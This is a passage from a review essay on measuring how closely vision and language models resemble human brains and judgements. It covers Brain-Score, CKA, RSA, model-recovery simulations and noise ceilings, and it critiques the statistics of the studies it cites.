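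Brain-Score also failed to predict how well networks represent textures. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "bumpy". For each of 12 networks, it grouped the pictures by the correlations between the features that the network detected, then measured how much information these groups gave about the human categories. The best networks captured about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5. The networks' scores on this measure had a correlation of −0.13 with their average Brain-Score and −0.17 with the neural part, and no component of Brain-Score correlated significantly with them.

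De Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that networks trained to recognise objects do not capture. Twelve networks, ten of them from three families, are too few to establish this. The correlation of −0.13 has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.65 to 0.48, so a moderate positive relation is still possible.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes testing a model layer's high neural score by comparing the layer's similarity to several brain regions with a real region's similarity to them. If a layer truly resembles IT, it should resemble V1 and V4 about as much as IT does. A layer that predicts every region equally well would fail this test if real regions differ in how well they predict one another.

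### Pairs of machines

Measures of behaviour and representation agree much better when researchers compare machines with each other. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, used three behavioural measures and three representational ones, including CKA, on images and videos. Within a dataset, the behavioural and representational measures had strong or very strong rank correlations. When Xu and colleagues pooled the datasets, nearly all the correlations were lower.

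This is good evidence that behaviour can reveal something about representation, but it concerns which networks resemble each other, not which network most resembles people. Pairs of networks range from close relatives to different designs. Person-network pairs were generally the least alike on the behavioural measures, so their similarity probably varies less, which would lower the correlations. Xu and colleagues had no internal data for people and said such comparisons were still needed. Two of their internal measures also used a network's confidence in each possible answer, which is only one step from its behaviour, so the agreement with CKA is more informative.

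Even two measures of errors can disagree. Suppose a person and a model misname the same 20 pictures out of 100. Their error consistency is a perfect 1, even if the person mistakes bears for cats and the model mistakes them for books. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed misclassification agreement, which uses only the pictures that both get wrong and measures how often their answers match, beyond chance.

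On distorted pictures, many pairs of systems scored high on either error consistency or misclassification agreement and low on the other. High error consistency with low misclassification agreement occurred mostly on heavily distorted pictures, where both systems were usually wrong. On one set of stylised pictures, pairs of people had lower misclassification agreement than most pairs of models, but not lower error consistency. The choice of measure could therefore change whether people appear to make more similar errors than networks do.

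### Whether better models are more brain-like

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. One study found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and fit to IT, though the relation was weaker among the best models. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that the trend had reversed, after testing 104 models on three of Brain-Score's IT datasets and 135 on their own recordings.

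In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that models' fit to inferior temporal (IT) cortex on Brain-Score rose with accuracy up to about 70 per cent, then fell. The best models at that point explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. They found similar reversals in a second set of IT recordings and in how closely models' attention maps matched people's.

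The 2023 paper illustrates the decline with a Pareto front, made up of the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and neural fit. The front is weaker evidence than it looks, because it slopes downward by definition. The negative correlation above 70 per cent is better evidence. Some examples show stagnation more than decline. For example, EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, fits IT about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. Gokce and Schrimpf, who controlled the training of their networks, also found a plateau in neural scores. The way developers trained the newest public models may therefore explain some of the decline.

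If the reversal is real, a single correlation can hide it. When one measure keeps rising with accuracy and another rises and then falls, the two agree among weak models and disagree among strong ones, so their overall correlation can be near zero. This may explain some of the low correlations that Ahlert and colleagues found. But fit to IT and fit to attention maps both rose and then fell as accuracy increased, which is another reason to doubt that they are unrelated.

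*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that better models are more brain-like. It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The photographs had captions, which allowed the comparison with language models. Brain-likeness had a correlation of 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy among the vision models, and 0.89 with an average of several benchmarks among the language models. The paper also reported that brain-likeness kept rising as models approached the maximum score on a benchmark.

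A positive correlation across all 594 models is compatible with a decline among the most accurate ones. A continued rise among those models would conflict with that decline if both studies measured the same thing, but they probably didn't. Shen and colleagues used human brain scans and CKA, while the IT studies used recordings from monkey neurons and linear predictivity. Because the species, recording method and formula all differ, nobody can tell from these results which difference explains the disagreement. Larger models also tend to have wider layers, and CKA is sensitive to the ratio of units to items, so this sensitivity could produce some of the correlation with performance.

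For vision models, Shen and colleagues found similar correlations between brain-likeness and scores on four benchmarks: 0.53 for ImageNet, 0.52 for its rebuilt test set, 0.50 for a relabelled version and 0.46 for a set of especially hard pictures. Their measure of brain-likeness therefore seems to reflect general image-recognition ability more than any skill specific to one benchmark.

### Language models and human concepts

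Different formulas for measuring language models' human likeness mostly agree when applied to the same human data. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects is more similar to a third. They used the answers to place 128 objects, such as "lion" and "banjo", in a space where similar objects are close together. They compared this space with one built from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people.

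Procrustes analysis, CKA and RSA gave closely matching results. This suggests that the choice among these formulas matters little, but all three ignore rotation and were applied to the same judgements. Their agreement doesn't show that using brain scans or another task would produce the same ranking of models.

Studdiford and colleagues also correlated their measure with ordinary benchmarks. The table sets their figures beside those of Shen and colleagues for brain scans.

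| Benchmark | Correlation with likeness to human concepts (Studdiford and colleagues) | Correlation with likeness to brain scans (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, or its harder version MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MATH | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The five benchmarks rank in the same order in both columns, although one study used similarity judgements about objects and the other used brain scans. The simplest explanation is that both measures of human likeness rise with general ability, and some benchmarks reflect it better than others. MUSR may be last because its scores are noisier.

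The two measures may still rank models quite differently. If both sets of correlations held for the same models, the correlations with BIG-Bench Hard would guarantee only that likeness to human concepts and likeness to brain scans correlate at 0.26 or higher. Their shared link to BIG-Bench Hard scores could produce a correlation of 0.62 even if the two measures had nothing distinctively human-like in common. When two measures of human likeness agree, researchers therefore need to control for ability, as they do with two reading tests.

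More capable models were not always more human-like. Some open models were more human-like than GPT-5.4 on the similarity task, despite scoring much lower than its reported 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. Word embeddings from fastText, an older and far smaller system, also did notably well, though Studdiford and colleagues could compare these with the human data directly, whereas the language models had to answer questions in a set format. Models trained to follow instructions were more human-like, and this training was the strongest predictor of likeness even after controlling for size and design. The training may make a model's concepts more human-like, or it may just make the model better at answering the questions.

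In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) applied two measures to the same human ratings. They had 211 people and four language models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental each one was. They correlated the models' ratings with people's directly, and used RSA to test whether sentences that people rated similarly to each other also got similar ratings from the models. With the first set of instructions, agreement with people was mostly lower on RSA than on the direct comparison. For Llama 3.2 on sarcastic sentences, the RSA correlation was 0.007.

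The ranking of the models largely transferred between the two measures, with GPT-4 first and Llama last on both, but the level of likeness did not. Four models provide little evidence, because two unrelated measures would put them in the same order one time in 24 by chance. RSA here compared patterns in the ratings, not the models' internal activity, so the difference between the two measures cannot show that models reach similar answers through different representations.

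In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs was more similar, and checked how often 12 models made the same choice. Each pair was two words, two pictures or one of each. The five models that handle both words and pictures all agreed with people most on pairs of pictures, less on mixed pairs and least on pairs of words. Because the measure of agreement was the same throughout, the format of the items must account for at least some of the difference.

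On the mixed pairs, these five models matched people's choices only 52 to 56 per cent of the time, but people hardly agreed with one another either. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they made the same choice in 85 of 161 cases (53 per cent). Most of these comparisons were probably mixed, because mixed comparisons received 1.4 judgements on average and the others received nine or ten. At that level of agreement, a model that always chose the majority view would match one person's choice at most about 62 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that models can differ only slightly in measured human likeness on mixed pairs. A ranking based on these pairs would probably not transfer even to a new group of people judging the same items.

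## Experiments that change the measure or the data and keep the models fixed

Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about the brain from how well networks match it. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) describes two examples. One team argued that the visual system has recurrent connections, which send activity back to earlier stages, partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better. Another team used a different measure and found that plain feedforward networks scored higher than those with branching or skip connections, which they took as a sign that feedforward connections matter in the brain.

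Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews work in which Brain-Score results rose with ImageNet accuracy and then levelled off. One study applying RSA to people's similarity judgements found no significant benefit from scale or architecture, and another RSA study found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. These studies differ in their models, data and measures, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. To find out which, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

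### One set of models under several measures

*Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that different measures gave inconsistent rankings of models, according to the summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. The July 2026 version, cited in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), has a slightly milder title, in which the conclusions "depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure".

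Feather and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, are more optimistic. They point out that measures with and without a fitted map have generally led to the same conclusions about broad trends in network design and training for rodent entorhinal cortex, primate visual cortex and human auditory cortex. Both views can be right, because measures may agree that trained networks beat older hand-built models but rank the best trained networks differently. Ordinary benchmarks also agree less about models of similar strength.

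*Only Brains Align with Brains* also compared two measures directly. The researchers used linear predictivity and RSA to score 47 image and video models against 19 visual regions, using brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second clips. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models scored highest on both measures. But the measures differed in how much room for improvement they showed. By linear predictivity, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, in almost every region. RSA showed no such saturation. The models, people and clips were the same, so the difference must come from the measure.

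Some disagreements come from the arithmetic alone. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* points out that CKA's usual formula gives high scores even to two sets of random numbers when there are few items and many voxels. For 100 pictures and 1,000 unrelated random units on each side, the usual formula averages about 0.91, while a corrected estimate averages about zero. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, CKA and RSA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts averages. Details like these therefore explain why the two disagree when they do, and a result that holds under both has little more support than a result that holds under one.

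*Measuring the Measures* asked how well each measure can tell different kinds of network apart. It compared 35 vision models with one another, using 50 pictures from each ImageNet class. The models came from six families, which differed in design and in whether training used labels. A good measure, on this approach, gives higher similarity to two models from the same family than to two from different families. The main statistic was

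d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances)

If pairs from the same family have an average similarity of 0.8, pairs from different families average 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 2. By convention, a d′ above 2 is strong separation. The table also gives a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each model is much closer to its own family than to another. The AUC is the chance that a random pair from the same family is more similar than a random pair from different families.

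| Measure | d′ | Silhouette score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Soft matching pairs individual units but lets a unit split its match among several partners. Linear predictivity came last on all three statistics, though its d′ was still just above 2. Among the three measures that fit a map, those with stricter maps separated the families better. This makes sense because a freer map can remove more of the differences between two networks before the measure compares them.

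The researchers acknowledge relying on the intuition that models of the same family should be more alike. Networks from different families may learn similar representations, in which case a measure that separates them sharply would overstate their differences. Many of the models are also closely related. The 14 ordinary convolutional networks include eight versions of VGG, and the four trained without labels all use ResNet-50, so a measure could do well by detecting close copies. The comparisons used only networks, with no noise and tens of thousands of pictures, so the ranking may not hold for noisy brain recordings made with a hundred pictures.

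A related study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024), checked whether measures of representation track differences in networks' behaviour, so it does not rely on the intuition about families. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed most closely with the behavioural comparisons. Linear predictivity, which also did poorly when judged by families, agreed only modestly.

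### Testing a measure against a known answer

With real human data, nobody knows which model is right, so nobody can check whether the best-scoring model is the right one. In model recovery, the analyst instead uses one model to simulate human responses, then runs the usual comparison on them as if they came from people. If the comparison works, the model that generated the responses should score best.

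Han, Poggio and Cheung tried this with one network's activity in place of brain recordings. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) summarises the results. When the true network was among the candidates, CKA ranked it highest, while linear regression identified most networks but not all. When the true network was missing, and the comparison could only show whether it was convolutional or a transformer, CKA did not separate the two families well, and regression was somewhat less likely to pick the wrong one. A stricter measure is therefore not better for every question. The simulations had no noise, so both measures would probably do worse on noisy data.

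Avitan and Golan simulated a noisier experiment. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three photographs, drawn from a set of 1,854. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and, for each, learned a linear map that stretches and mixes its units to predict these choices as well as possible. The similarity S of two pictures is the inner product of their representations after the map. The network then tends to reject the picture that is not in the most similar pair:

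probability of rejecting a = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

Here S_bc is the similarity of pictures b and c, and T sets how random the choices are. If T is 1, S_bc is 2 and the other two similarities are 1, the network rejects picture a 58 per cent of the time, and b and c 21 per cent each. People are also inconsistent. The majority choice of the other participants predicts one person's choice 67.8 per cent of the time, and Avitan and Golan adjusted T so that each network's simulated choices were as hard to predict as a person's.

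Each of the 20 networks then generated choices in turn. All 20, including the one that had generated the data, learned a map from scratch and predicted choices about pictures they had not trained on. Avitan and Golan repeated this 30 times for each generating network, for 600 simulations at each of 18 amounts of training data.

A random guess would find the right network 5 per cent of the time. The comparison found it less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand choices to learn from, and less than half the time with 100,000, a typical size for a smaller experiment. With 4.2 million, the success rate levelled off below 80 per cent. Easier questions did not help much. In a larger set of 30 networks, the comparison identified the right kind of training (with labels, without labels, or on pictures paired with text) in only 73.7 per cent of simulations.

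The four cards show why a free linear map causes this problem. Model M is the human square stretched, and Model R is the human square rotated. A linear map can turn either into the other, so after fitting they predict the same choices, and you could not tell from any amount of data which model generated them. Fitting also brings real networks closer together, even though they are not exact linear copies of each other.

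A version of OpenAI's CLIP often wrongly ranked first on data that other networks had generated, and four networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. The networks that Avitan and Golan often failed to recover started with a layout far from the human one, so they needed a large transformation. The fitting procedure penalises large transformations, which may be why a network that started closer could fit the simulated choices better than the network that had generated them. Networks whose fitted representations were spread over many dimensions were also harder to recover. The number of units did not explain the failures, since recovery did not improve when every network had 500 features.

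Avitan and Golan could make recovery more accurate by restricting the map, for example by allowing it to stretch units but not mix them, but the networks then predicted real people's choices less well. With the free map, several networks came close to the best possible score on the human data, and none was significantly better than the others. An analyst who wants to report the highest score would choose the free map, although it was the worst one they tried at telling networks apart.

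Avitan and Golan studied only one behavioural task, and they warn that the problem could be more or less severe for neural recordings. But their test was easier than real research in one respect, because the true answer was always among the candidates. No network in a real comparison is an exact copy of human vision. So when several networks tie under a free linear map, researchers have little reason to conclude that the networks represent the world similarly.

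### Different networks with similar brain scores

Such ties are common in brain data. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) found that networks with very different designs matched visual cortex about equally well. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers was negligible, as *Measuring the Measures* notes. The variety of pictures a network was trained on had the most consistent effect on the match.

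Fitting may account for part of this. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine networks with brain scans. Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variation than untrained ones. Fitting the networks to the brain data improved the match by a further 124 per cent. When fitting adds this much, a high final score partly reflects the analyst's adjustments after training.

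But networks can score similarly without any fitting. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with brain scans of people looking at natural and artificial images. Results were similar across designs and training methods, with or without recurrent connections. The networks captured low-level representations of real objects very well but did not fully capture high-level ones, and for artificial objects they fell short at both levels. Similar scores can therefore mean that all the networks share the same shortcoming.

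Networks might also tie because they have learned much the same representation. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* supports this. It separated networks' representations into individual dimensions and found that those shared by many networks were also the most similar to the brain. This held in every network, layer and person scanned. Simulations showed that the method would not produce this relation automatically. The result also held when the researchers matched dimensions one to one, without reweighting them, so flexible fitting can't explain it.

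*Only Brains Align with Brains* suggests another reason for such convergence. Natural scenes have strong regularities, and any system that learns to see may pick them up. If so, networks and brains do share a general-purpose representation of images. Equal scores would accurately reflect that shared representation, but would reveal little about whether networks and brains recognise objects by the same computation.

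Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used a controlled experiment to test which picture features let networks predict IT neurons. They concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment with IT. As Feather and colleagues describe the claim, the networks' success depended disproportionately on the pictures' backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reject the criticism because IT carries information about more than an object's category, and a model of IT should predict that too. The two sides disagree about which property to measure, since predicting responses to backgrounds is a success for a model of all of IT but mostly irrelevant for a model of object recognition.

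Language studies face a further problem, because people usually read or listen to continuous text during the recording. Brain scans change slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike. If analysts assign moments to the training and test sets at random, most test moments have a training moment just before and just after them. Suppose the correlation between signals one moment apart is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The two neighbours then predict about 90 per cent of the variation at a test moment, without any information about the words. A language model's representation could therefore get a high score just by changing gradually through the text.

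Analysts can largely prevent this by holding out a continuous stretch of the recording. The same signal predicts only about 12 per cent when it is ten moments away from the nearest training data. Analysts can also check whether simple features, such as sentence length or a word's position in the sentence, predict the recording as well as the language model does. If they do, even a high score is not evidence that the model processes language as people do.

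### Another brain as the standard

Researchers usually judge a model against a noise ceiling, which they calculate from how well repeated recordings of the same brain agree. Because brains also differ from one another, Feather and colleagues think researchers should report how similar two brains are on the same measure and require no more than that of a model. If a model scores 0.54 after correction for noise and another animal's brain scores 0.60, the model reaches only 54 per cent of the noise ceiling but 90 per cent of the other brain's score.

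By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report figures of around 90 per cent for common tests of macaque IT, scans of human responses to natural images, and mouse visual cortex. In primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, however, the best models are far less similar to the animals than the animals are to each other, and RSA shows a clear gap for human hearing. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers should build new benchmarks where models still fall short instead of pursuing small gains on old ones.

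The NeuroAI Turing Test proposed by Feather and colleagues compares two sets of distances, those between every pair of brains and those between the model and each brain. A model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. But animal studies are often small. Three animals give only three distances in each set, and a two-sided rank test on three against three can never produce a p-value below 0.10. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, even a very poor model would pass the statistical test, and only the second condition could rule it out. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make the standard too lenient, and recommend checking whether the similarity between animals keeps rising as the dataset grows.

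Noise can also make the standard too lenient, because another brain is a noisy predictor and a network usually is not. Suppose half the variation in each person's recording is a signal common to everyone and half is noise. Two people's recordings then correlate 0.5. A model that captures only half the variation in the common signal also correlates 0.5 with a person's recording, so it appears to match a brain as well as another brain does. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between people to 1 but the model's only to 0.71. Feather and colleagues require this correction for both the model-to-brain and brain-to-brain comparisons. In the video study, averaging the nine other people gave a substantially higher standard than comparing pairs of people, so noisy scans may explain part of the apparent saturation.

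The standard also varies between regions. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) first compared two sets of electrodes in the same region of the same animal. These should match perfectly on average, but conventional CKA estimates were far too low when there were few neurons. With a corrected estimator, the CKA between animals was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. A model that scored 0.3 in both IT and V1 would match IT as well as another animal's IT does, but would score only half as high as another animal's V1 does on V1. Anyone who compares raw scores between regions could easily misjudge which region a model matches better.

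Comparisons between brains can also help researchers choose the measure. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using the narrowest class of maps that still accurately predicts a brain area in one animal from the same area in another. Maps that are too strict make the same area look different in two animals, and maps that are too flexible make different areas look the same. This offers a way to decide whether a measure should treat stretching as a difference. If how strongly the same area represents a distinction varies between animals, the measure should ignore that variation in models too, but if it hardly varies, a model that represents the distinction more strongly or weakly is less like a brain.

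*Only Brains Align with Brains* tested how each brain region relates to all the others by using each region of one person's brain to predict all 19 regions of another's. The resulting profile was much the same from person to person but distinct for each region. For six of the 19 regions, the profile also resembled the pattern of physical connections in scans of 1,065 other people more closely than expected by chance.

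Many models that tied on RSA score for a region had quite different profiles. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the best overall scores, matched the profiles of most regions poorly. Under linear predictivity, they predicted V1 about as well as they predicted higher areas, which a good model of V1 should not do. No model matched the profiles as closely as people matched each other. The number of ties may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted a model as tied if its average fell within the top model's margin of error. That margin reflects differences between the ten people, which probably raise or lower all the models' scores together. Comparing the models person by person might therefore have separated some of them.

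Better methods should remove some of these disagreements. Uncorrected CKA, randomly split recordings and overly flexible linear maps can all produce misleadingly high scores. But V-JEPA 2 would probably still have good scores and poor profiles, because predicting a region's activity is different from relating to other regions as that region does. Representing a distinction at all is also different from representing it as strongly as a brain does.
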